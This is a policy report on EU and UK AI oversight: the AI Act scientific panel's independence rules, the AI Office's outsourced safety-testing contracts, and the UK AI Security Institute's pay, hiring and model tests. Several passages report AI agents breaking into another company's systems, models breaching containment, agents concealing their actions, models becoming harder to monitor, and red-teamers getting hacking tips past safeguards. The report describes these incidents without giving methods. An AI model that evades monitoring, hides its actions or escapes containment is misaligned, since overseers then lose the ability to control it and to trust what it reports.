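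The regulation gives no daily rate of pay. It refers to the Commission's existing provisions, particularly Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation, the law on how the EU spends its budget. The call for members didn't give a rate either, so scientists had to apply without knowing how much they would be paid per day.

Low or uncertain fees matter less on the panel than low salaries do in the AI Office, because panel members already have an income. The fees probably have more effect on which work members do. If three members each spent ten days on a question from the office, the Commission would pay for 30 days of work, but it would pay nothing if they spent the same time on an alert of their own.

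A professor with classes to teach may struggle to spend ten working days on an alert. Someone whose job at a safety organisation is already to study dangerous models could do much of the work in office hours. Alerts are therefore more likely to come from members who work at safety organisations or outside evaluators, and some of those members have the most difficult conflicts of interest.

Paying for every alert, however, would give members a financial reason to write them. The Commission could reduce that incentive by paying only for alerts that a majority of the panel had approved. Members would still go unpaid for rejected alerts, but the policy would cost the EU very little unless alerts became common.

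### Members who work for outside evaluators

Members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the regulation, a member can't be employed by a provider during the two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. The call for members ruled out any contract with a provider. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the Commission presumably applies the regulation's narrower rule.

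Neither version excludes people who work for outside evaluators. Adam Gleave, a British member, comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that has a contract with the AI Office. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Markus Anderljung is from GovAI, which researches AI policy.

When a laboratory hires an evaluator, it contracts with the organisation, not the individual, so the rule on members' contracts doesn't seem to cover that contract. The AI Office is considering a broader test for the evaluators that providers use to check their own models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed scoring system, which the office discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Under the proposal, evaluators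 should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

The Commission's July 2026 rules on evaluations cover an expert's past contracts with providers, while the panel's ban applies only from the time of application. A scientist whose consultancy for a laboratory ended the day before she applied could join the panel, but the Commission might still find her unsuitable to test a model.

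For everything else, the panel relies on disclosure. The European Commission publishes members' declarations of interests with their biographies. Members declare any employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on advisory bodies and research support from the previous five years, including support for their institution. They also declare current investments above a set value. Miles Brundage, an American member who worked at OpenAI until 2024, would have to list that job, and Gleave would have to list FAR.AI.

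The form defines a conflict of interest as any interest that may compromise a member's independence or that others could reasonably see as doing so. Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Shares in a laboratory, for example, aren't covered by the ban on employment and contracts, so someone has to judge whether they matter. The Commission takes possible conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. The regulation doesn't specify whether a member with a conflict may vote on an alert, and leaves this to the panel's rules of procedure.

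The regulation specifically bans panel members from having ties to providers, but not from having ties to the AI Office. Gleave's organisation works for the office, and Alessandro Abate, the office's lead scientific adviser, was still listed as a panel member in November 2026. If he keeps both roles, he could vote for an alert and then advise the office on how to respond to it.

There are good arguments for excluding people who work for evaluators from the panel. A member who did might share her employer's reasons for going easy on a laboratory. She might also have a reason to be too harsh, because an alert can lead the office to commission more tests, possibly from her employer. Since the panel advises on how to test models, she could recommend methods that her employer sells. Even if she did none of this, a company under investigation could use her job to attack the panel's advice.

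Excluding people who work for outside evaluators would deprive the panel of a lot of practical skill. The independence rule already excludes employees of the laboratories, and evaluators are probably the next best source, because their staff regularly test new models, sometimes before release. Most panel members work at universities, and many know a great deal about designing tests. But getting a model to show its full ability takes recent practice, and few academics have as much of it as people who test models for a living.

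The panel's size also limits the influence of any one group. Ten members from evaluators would need the support of 21 others to raise an alert, although their colleagues might well defer to them on technical points. It seems better to keep these members and exclude them from particular decisions. For example, a member could abstain on any model that her employer had tested for a fee, and leave work on standards for evaluators to others. The panel would need to write these rules down and publish the names of members who stepped aside, so that outsiders could tell whether members were following the rules.

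### The panel's first six months

The panel had been in place for a few weeks when AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. The members discussed incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether it is still possible to monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

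After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk says the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, one of the subjects of the October meeting.

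This contribution was probably valuable, because a company can easily give a vague answer to a vague question. It was also simpler than the formal procedure, because the requests were the office's own and the panel didn't need a rapporteur backed by 20 members. But members may not get to see the replies, since the regulation provides for access only when the panel itself has asked for the information.

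The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and Bengio as co-chair, was quicker to comment publicly on the break-in. It announced its assessment on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably keep AI agents under control, and it warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

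The UN brief appeared 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting, so a large group of outside experts can produce an assessment within a couple of months of an incident. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU panel, which was helping an enforcement office question the companies and had less reason to publish.

In November Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, introduced the panel to the Advisory Forum, which also advises on the AI Act and has members from business, civil society and academia. Two days later Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced it to the AI Board, an advisory body of member-state representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

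The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, when almost a quarter of its members' two-year term had passed. The AI Office told the members about its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. They then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

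The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert or an opinion by that date. Neither the European Commission's account of the meeting nor its page about the panel mentions one. The office could have received an alert without announcing it, but the panel was still deciding on the scope of its first tasks, so it had probably not sent one.

The Commission's page doesn't list any rules of procedure either, although the regulation requires them to be published. These rules would settle whether silence counts as a vote for an alert and when a member with a conflict of interest has to step aside. The Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, adopted its own rules on 16 November.

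## The EU contracts with outside safety firms

The scientific panel's members have little time to build tests, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The office therefore pays outside organisations for some of the technical work. Under the tender "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), contractors study how general-purpose models could cause harm, build tests for those harms and run tests when the office asks.

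The planned budget was €9.08 million. According to Werner (2025) in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. Spending this money on contracts lets the office bring in experts without creating new posts or changing its pay scales.

### What the Commission asked for

The tender has six parts, or lots. Four cover one risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A fifth covers sociotechnical risks, meaning broad social harms such as discrimination or threats to free speech. Lot 6 is a shared system for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, for example by operating a web browser. The system includes software, help with cloud computing and a method for running the tests.

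The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, lists similar tasks for each of the five risk lots, though their scope varies. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office. In a workshop on biological weapons, for example, participants might work out each stage between a novice's first idea and a usable virus, and ask where a chatbot would help most. Contractors use the results to produce a risk model (an account of how the harm could come about), a set of scenarios, and thresholds.

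A threshold is the level of ability at which the office should treat a model's risk as serious. For example, a model might reach it if novices using the model completed a harmless stand-in procedure twice as often as novices with only a search engine. A company facing a fine would probably challenge a number like that first, so the office's staff need to understand why the contractors chose it.

The contractors then build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". They also fit existing public tests into the risk model. Public tests let the office compare its results with other people's, but a company may have trained its model on similar questions. If a model scored far better on a public virology test than on private questions of the same difficulty, the office would have reason to distrust the public score.

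Contractors also write a standard procedure and a reporting template, so that the office can compare reports from two evaluators testing the same model. They give regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

Besides this preparation and monitoring, the office can order complex evaluations when it needs them, including human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. This on-demand work comes closest to what a regulator needs when a worrying model appears.

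### Who does what on the weapons lot

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium for Lot 1, which covers CBRN weapons. It announced the three-year project on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), which divides the work among six organisations:

| Organisation | Position | Speciality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI | Lead | AI safety research and red-teaming |
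| SecureBio | Partner | Biological threats |
| SaferAI | Partner | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | CBRN threats |
| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Building and running evaluations |

SecureBio has published the most detail about its share of the work (SecureBio, 2026). It will supply tests it already has, including its Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how much a model knows about virology work. It will also write new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and build software to make biological testing more consistent. It will check the quality of the tests and have human experts take them, because a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a trained virologist would do.

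FAR.AI has promised to assess frontier models as well as supply the office with tests. In its newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, it says it will also check whether proposed safeguards reduce the risks. If a company responded to a bad test result by promising a new filter, for example, the office would need someone to try to get around it.

The consortium can therefore contribute to most steps of an evaluation, from choosing which danger to test for to interpreting the results. The main exception is getting access to the model. A contractor can buy a company's public product, but to get a version without safeguards it needs either the company's consent or the Commission's legal powers. If the Commission wanted FAR.AI to test such a version, it could try to appoint FAR.AI's staff as independent experts under Article 92.

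The AI Office still decides whether to open a formal evaluation, and the Commission decides what to require of the company afterwards. If the consortium reported that a model had crossed the threshold for help with a virus, the report alone wouldn't oblige the company to act.

### The other contractors

Technopolis Group, a research and consulting firm, is working on the sociotechnical lot. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The firm will design risk models, evaluations and what it calls a technical compliance toolkit.

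FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. It has run a study of AI persuasion with nearly 3,000 participants. The announcements by FAR.AI and Technopolis Group do not name the organisations that lead the lots on cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and agent testing, or give the value of any contract.

Lot 1 went to organisations that specialise in AI safety and biological threats, which partly answers a complaint SamuelK (2025) made while the tender was open. He wrote in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* that the same consultants usually win AI tenders because they know the paperwork, whatever they know about AI. He works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, and he was offering bidders its help for free. Technopolis Group is closer to the firms he had in mind, but it knew the subject from having helped the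 AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

Contracts also give the office access to people it can't employ. An American virologist at SecureBio can write tests for the AI Office, although the citizenship rule would bar her from its contract posts. Foreign bidders still face some restrictions. A GPT-generated summary of the tender, posted by SamuelK, suggests these restrictions don't apply to subcontractors, who only have to pass checks for sanctions and grounds for exclusion.

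### How many people the money buys

If all six contracts last three years, as the two announced ones do, the €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year, or an average of €0.5 million a year per lot. The table shows each lot's planned value, taken from SamuelK's post, and an estimate of how many full-time specialists it could pay for at €200,000 each a year, including overheads and computing power.

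| Lot | Planned value | Per year | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. CBRN weapons | €1.8 million | €600,000 | 3 |
| 2. Cyberattacks | €2 million | €667,000 | 3.3 |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | €600,000 | 3 |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €400,000 | 2 |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | €400,000 | 2 |
| 6. System for testing agents | €1.08 million | €360,000 | 1.8 |

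The whole tender would therefore pay for about 15 people. That estimate may be too high, given the salaries that outside evaluators such as METR offer. At €300,000 each, the tender would pay for ten people, and Lot 1 would pay for two.

The final contracts may differ somewhat from the plan. *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), an entry on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro, gives an estimated value of €9.33 million for the formal call in July. That differs from the planned amount by less than 3%, which would pay for about one specialist for little more than a year.

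On Lot 1, six organisations would share the work of two or three full-time people. This can make sense if the AI Office needs a nuclear expert for a few weeks a year and a virologist for several months. But few of the people involved will spend most of their time on its work, and coordinating six organisations uses some of the budget.

Human uplift studies could use up the money quickly. Suppose a study paid 100 volunteers €300 a day for five days. The payments alone would come to €150,000, a quarter of Lot 1's average annual budget, before the cost of renting a laboratory or analysing the results. The office could probably afford an occasional study of this size, but not one for every major model.

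Counting specialists understates what the office gets, because the contractors bring work that other people have already paid for. SecureBio, for example, can reuse its Virology Capabilities Test. A new employee in Brussels might need months to write something comparable, and would still have to find expert virologists to check it.

### Nine months from notice to announcement

The Commission first announced the tender in spring 2025, and MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported it on 2 May. At that stage firms could only register their interest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The formal call followed on 10 July, and bidders had until 25 August. Technopolis Group started work in January 2026, and the winners of the weapons and sociotechnical lots announced their contracts in the first week of February.

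Nine months passed between MLex's report and the announcements. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while bidders were still writing their proposals, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The AI Office could not have used this tender to have a contractor test either model on release.

The delay matters less now that the contracts are running, because the office can order an evaluation from an existing contractor instead of holding a new tender for each model. The work also began more than six months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, which left some time to hold workshops and prepare tests.

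How quickly a contractor can start on an urgent order now matters more. The equivalent of two or three full-time specialists can't run an uplift study over a weekend, and they may be busy with another client when the order arrives. The office could reduce this problem by paying a contractor to keep a small team available, though that would leave less money for building tests.

New models can also arrive close together. In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received two frontier models to test within days of each other, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. One company had just released its model, and the other had spent months negotiating access. A contract with a testing firm wouldn't have shortened those negotiations.

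Contracting took at least as long as hiring for the office's 2027 posts probably will. But a successful tender brings in whole teams at once, with people who are used to working together.

A buyer can save time by choosing from suppliers who have already registered. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used a government purchasing system for AI suppliers to hire a partner for cyber and autonomy tests, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The AI Office could set up a similar system before its current contracts end.

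### Contractors with other clients

A contractor that hopes to win work from a laboratory might give that laboratory's model easy tests or understate a worrying result, and the AI Office might not notice.

Laboratories can have an influence without hiring the contractor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing frontier AI companies, reports in *Latest from the FMF* that it supported the development of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test through its work with the AI Safety Fund. The Commission is thus getting a test that the industry it supervises helped to develop.

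The funding doesn't make the test a bad one, because somebody has to fund difficult tests and paying for the questions is different from paying for a favourable result. The companies' familiarity with the test is probably a bigger problem, since a company could train its model to refuse just those questions. The Commission therefore has good reason to insist on private tests as well.

The Commission requires bidders for at least some of its digital contracts to declare conflicts of interest. The department that ran the AI safety tender also issued one for chatbots that explain EU digital laws, titled *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots*. Bidders must declare that they have no conflict of interest and no "professional conflicting interest", which broadly means other business that could affect how well or how fairly they do the job. They also list their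 subcontractors and each one's share of the work. The AI safety tender probably required a similar declaration, since the same department ran both and the risk of a conflict is much greater in safety work.

A declaration made when a firm bids is of limited use over a three-year contract, because a contractor with no laboratory clients in August 2025 could sign one in 2027. The office would need the contractor to report new clients as it signs them, and the power to take particular tasks away from it.

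The Commission's July 2026 rules on experts' past contracts with providers offer some protection, but they came five months after the announcements and cover evaluations under Article 92. They don't obviously cover a contractor who chairs a workshop or proposes a threshold, although either task could affect the result of every later test.

The office could handle many conflicts of interest by dividing the work. If a contractor had tested OpenAI's models for a fee, it could still write virology questions for the Commission, and someone else could run them on OpenAI's next model. A six-member consortium makes this easier, but the office would have to check the clients of every member and subcontractor. It should also check the scientific panel, where Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Markus Anderljung of GovAI might otherwise advise on their employers' work.

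The notice's phrase "private to the Commission" makes clear that outsiders shouldn't see the new tests, but not who owns them or whether a contractor may reuse the software and methods behind them. If the Commission didn't own the tests outright, it might need the contractor's permission to change them or give them to a new supplier.

Ownership also doesn't prevent people from using what they remember of the questions they wrote. A SecureBio employee who writes private questions for the Commission might later help a laboratory with its own tests, and could give it a good idea of what the Commission considers dangerous without copying anything. The Commission could restrict such work for a year or two, but scientists with other offers might then refuse to work on its tests.

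### A small pool of suppliers

Few organisations can test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, so several governments use the same suppliers. SecureBio, for example, also has an agreement worth up to $3 million with the American centre CAISI, according to Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*.

CAISI also chose Signature Science (2025), a company with experience of chemical and biological threats, for the same kind of agreement, with the same maximum value. British records suggest that fewer firms are available for some other work. According to Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement website, AISI awarded a contract in October 2025 after receiving a single bid, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons". But AISI hadn't advertised the contract, so other firms may have been able to do the work.

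Governments that use the same supplier may repeat its mistakes. If SecureBio underestimated how much a model could help with one class of virus, the EU and the US might both miss the danger and take each other's results as confirmation. They might also need the same few virologists in the same week, after an incident or a major model release, when the AI laboratories would want them too.

A supplier that works for several governments can use what it learns from one government's tests to improve another's, and similar methods make results easier to compare across the Atlantic. SecureBio can also keep more biologists on permanent contracts if several governments pay for its work. The AI Office could get most of these benefits and limit the risk by asking a second organisation to check a sample of the tests and keeping some questions for itself.

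### Buying expertise or building it

The strongest case for contractors is that they can pay enough to hire good engineers. In 2025 Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that EU countries were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. He was talking about national regulators, but the AI Office has the same difficulty.

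But employees are cheaper. The Commission's staffing estimate for the Digital Omnibus works out at about €145,000 a year per full-time employee, so the tender's €3 million a year would pay for about 21 employees, compared with 10 to 15 outside specialists. Those employees would work only for the office and could follow a case from the first information request to a court hearing.

The comparison assumes that the office could find 21 suitable people, which is doubtful for the rarest skills. The office has little chance of filling a permanent post with a virologist who has also tested language models, and it might not have enough work for a radiological weapons expert even if it found one. It would do better to employ people whose skills it needs all year, such as engineers who can draw out a model's abilities and statisticians who can judge the results.

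An office that has recruited technical staff may still need to buy tests. AISI has its own technical staff and still wanted outside evaluations to "massively increase" the number in its suite, according to Tenderbase (2025), a website that lists public contracts. It needed more tests than its employees could write, and they were able to judge the ones it bought.

The AI Office was less able to do the same when it awarded its contracts. Bids were due in August 2025, four months before the Commission appointed a permanent head for the safety unit and almost a year before it filled the post of lead scientific adviser. The unit already had specialists who could assess the bids, but the Commission set the terms of three years of scientific work without the adviser who would be responsible for its quality.

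That person, Alessandro Abate, now supports the office's assessment of general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation, according to the University of Oxford. He and his colleagues could check a contractor's work by repeating a sample of its tests, giving it a model whose abilities they already know, or asking another contractor to try to get a higher score. Each check takes staff time and computing power, so the office needs a core of engineers no matter how much testing it buys.

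When a contract ends, the Commission will keep the contractor's reports, scenarios and tests, but it could lose much of the practical knowledge behind them, such as which prompts improve a model's performance or why a task broke halfway through. Engineers often don't write these things down. The Commission's AI Office can keep more of this knowledge by having its own staff run tests alongside the contractors and by requiring code that another team can use.

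These contracts could all end at about the same time, whereas employees' departures are usually spread over several years, even with the Commission's six-year limit on contract agents forcing some of them out. The sociotechnical work finishes at the end of 2028, and Lot 1 should finish around then. If a new tender also takes nine months, the Commission will have to announce it by the end of March 2028 to avoid a gap.

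## The UK AI Security Institute: higher pay without regulatory powers

The AI Office buys outside expertise partly because it can't raise its own salaries. In Britain, AISI adds a large allowance to the civil service pay of its technical staff, and it can hire some of them without an open competition. It has over 100 technical employees, more than twice as many people as the AI Office's entire safety unit. But AISI can't make a company hand over a model or fine one that refuses.

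### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. The team spent about four months recruiting people who could evaluate frontier models. On 2 November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned it into a permanent body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. (The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025.)

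Ministers didn't need a new law to set up AISI because they created it as a team inside an existing department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That is a large part of why it could start so quickly, and also why it has no legal powers over companies.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year, according to its *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks*. Press reports often give larger sums. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, gives £240 million from 2025, which probably covers between three and four years at that annual rate. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

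The institute hired well-known people early. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their presence may have helped attract others, as Petropoulos and Reddel would expect. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express, describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who left Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards.

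The profile puts AISI's total staff at roughly 100, while AISI claims more than 100 technical staff alone. By either count, it has far more evaluators than the AI Office.

AISI could offer Davies a job because it accepts almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsors visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules.

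Security vetting restricts foreign recruits more than nationality rules do. Two common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, so an engineer from California could start on some projects straight away, but she might have to wait two years to work with intelligence staff on, say, a biological threat.

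### How the allowance works

AISI pays technical staff a base salary that follows civil service pay, plus a technical allowance that brings the total closer to market pay. Staff receive the allowance as ordinary pay.

Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for its cyber team. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advertisement from 2025 gives the same totals, but divides them differently:

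| Level | Total salary, both years | Base in 2025 | Base in 2026 | Allowance in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

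In 2025 a level 7 employee at AISI received £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 allowance, which made up 53% of her pay. By 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so the total was unchanged and the allowance made up 49% of it. Base pay rose by between 8% and 12% across the five levels, but total pay for new employees stayed the same at every level, and inflation has reduced its real value.

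AISI contributes 28.97% of an employee's base salary to their pension and nothing on the allowance. At level 7, where the base and allowance total £145,000, the contribution is about £21,600 a year. It would be about £42,000 if it covered the full amount. Moving £5,835 from the allowance to the base adds about £1,700 a year to the pension contribution.

The arrangement lets AISI pay an engineer far more than other civil servants at the same grade without changing the grade's pay scale, which covers thousands of other people. It also saves money on pensions, because an engineer with a headline salary of £145,000 gets the pension of someone who earns about half as much. That pension is still generous by private-sector standards, so AISI's offers are better than the salary alone suggests, but by less than a candidate might assume from the 28.97%.

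### One engineer and three offers

If AISI offered the Polish engineer from the AI Office example £110,000, the middle of level 5, that would be about $147,000 at the exchange rate the New York Times used in its profile. The middle of the range that Transformer found at the AI Office is about $88,000, and the middle of the laboratory range in *Regulating AI Agents* is about $332,000, not counting any shares.

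Tax changes the comparison considerably. After British income tax and national insurance, she would keep about £72,000 of the AISI salary, before her own pension contributions. The figures for the other two employers again use rough assumptions of no tax at the Commission and 45% at the laboratory.

| Employer | Salary before tax | Salary after tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | $88,000 | $88,000 |
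| AISI | $147,000 | $96,000 |
| Laboratory | $332,000 | $182,000 |

AISI would pay her about two-thirds more than the AI Office before tax, but only about a tenth more after it. At the top of the two scales, £145,000 at AISI leaves about $118,000 after tax, roughly the same as the AI Office's highest offer of $120,000. AISI's real advantage is somewhat larger, because Commission staff pay some tax, which these figures leave out. The laboratory would still pay her roughly twice as much as either government.

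So higher pay can't be the main reason AISI has more technical staff than the AI Office. Other parts of the offer probably matter more. She lives in London and wouldn't have to move. The 2025 research post was permanent, while the Commission would guarantee her one year. AISI promises its staff plenty of computing power, chances to publish, and access to several models before release. Her British colleague, who is ineligible for the Commission's contract posts, could apply to AISI too.

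### Hiring without an open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The department advertises a post, judges every applicant against the same criteria and appoints the best one. This guards against officials hiring their friends, but it takes time.

The best AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, says AISI asked it for help in 2024. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from fair and open competition if the needs of the civil service justify this. DSIT argued that AISI had to start work quickly on an urgent goal and that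 the skills it needed didn't exist elsewhere in government.

The Commission then tried out Class Approvals, which each cover a category of appointments and let AISI recruit a limited number of people within agreed conditions. If someone had just left a laboratory, for example, AISI could interview her that week without advertising the post and waiting for other candidates.

The conditions specify the type of role and how AISI must assess candidates, including through technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports on its use of the approvals, and the Commission monitors whether it complies. After the pilot went well, the Commission raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and it has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

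One of the remaining safeguards is that the Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2, a senior management grade, and above. But most engineers at AISI are probably below that grade, so the public list wouldn't show who they are or how many AISI hired this way.

Favouritism is a risk because frontier AI evaluation is a small field in which many people know each other. An interview panel of former colleagues may overrate a candidate who shares their views. Technical tests help because weak programmers will struggle with them even if they have friends at the institute, but the tests don't help good programmers who never heard about the job.

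The Commission presents the scheme as a success but does not say how many people were hired, how long hiring took, or how many stayed. The exceptions are also meant for a fixed period, so they suit urgent recruitment better than permanent careers.

AISI also uses ordinary recruitment. Candidates for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills tests such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. An engineer who has applied to technology companies would recognise most of this process, but would probably find the AI Office's multiple-choice exam less familiar.

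### What the staff have produced

AISI's best-known results come from its tests of hacking ability. One test simulates an attack on a company's computer network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026 AISI gave this task to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. It was the first model to finish the task, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

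Ten attempts are enough to show that both models can succeed, but not to rank them. With three successes out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the range for two out of ten is nearly as wide. The simulated network also had no human defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether either model would succeed against a well-defended company.

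AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and ministers cited them almost at once in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The letter reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. It also gave AISI's estimate that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Six days is very fast for a government, and it would have been hard without staff who already had the tasks and computing systems ready.

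Davies's team has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. It needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This probably makes the models safer, but the company decides whether a fix is good enough and whether to release the model in the meantime.

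AISI also has influence at the top of government. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had warned in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He used the letter to argue for an international agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI added that it remained highly uncertain.

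### Access by agreement

All of this testing depends on companies' consent, which the leading laboratories mostly gave for about three years. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

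Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The company gave no direct explanation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

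Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

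American officials wanted to secure US systems before other countries received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the Americans must have finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it before release, or made an exception for it. A request that AISI test models second would affect it much less than a ban, as long as the American tests were quick.

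AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to MPs that the institute had lost access to Mythos 5.1. He argued that its relationships still let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He had a point, because AISI doesn't need to test every minor update, and Astra was probably the more important of the two September launches. But version numbers are a poor guide to danger, and AISI can't know whether Mythos 5.1 was a minor update without testing it.

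AISI can still test a model once the public can buy it, but that is too late to influence the release, and the public version has safeguards that AISI would sometimes want the company to switch off. Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, was available only to approved American organisations, so AISI couldn't test it this way.

The British government had some warning. In June the United States temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of the newspaper's later reporting.

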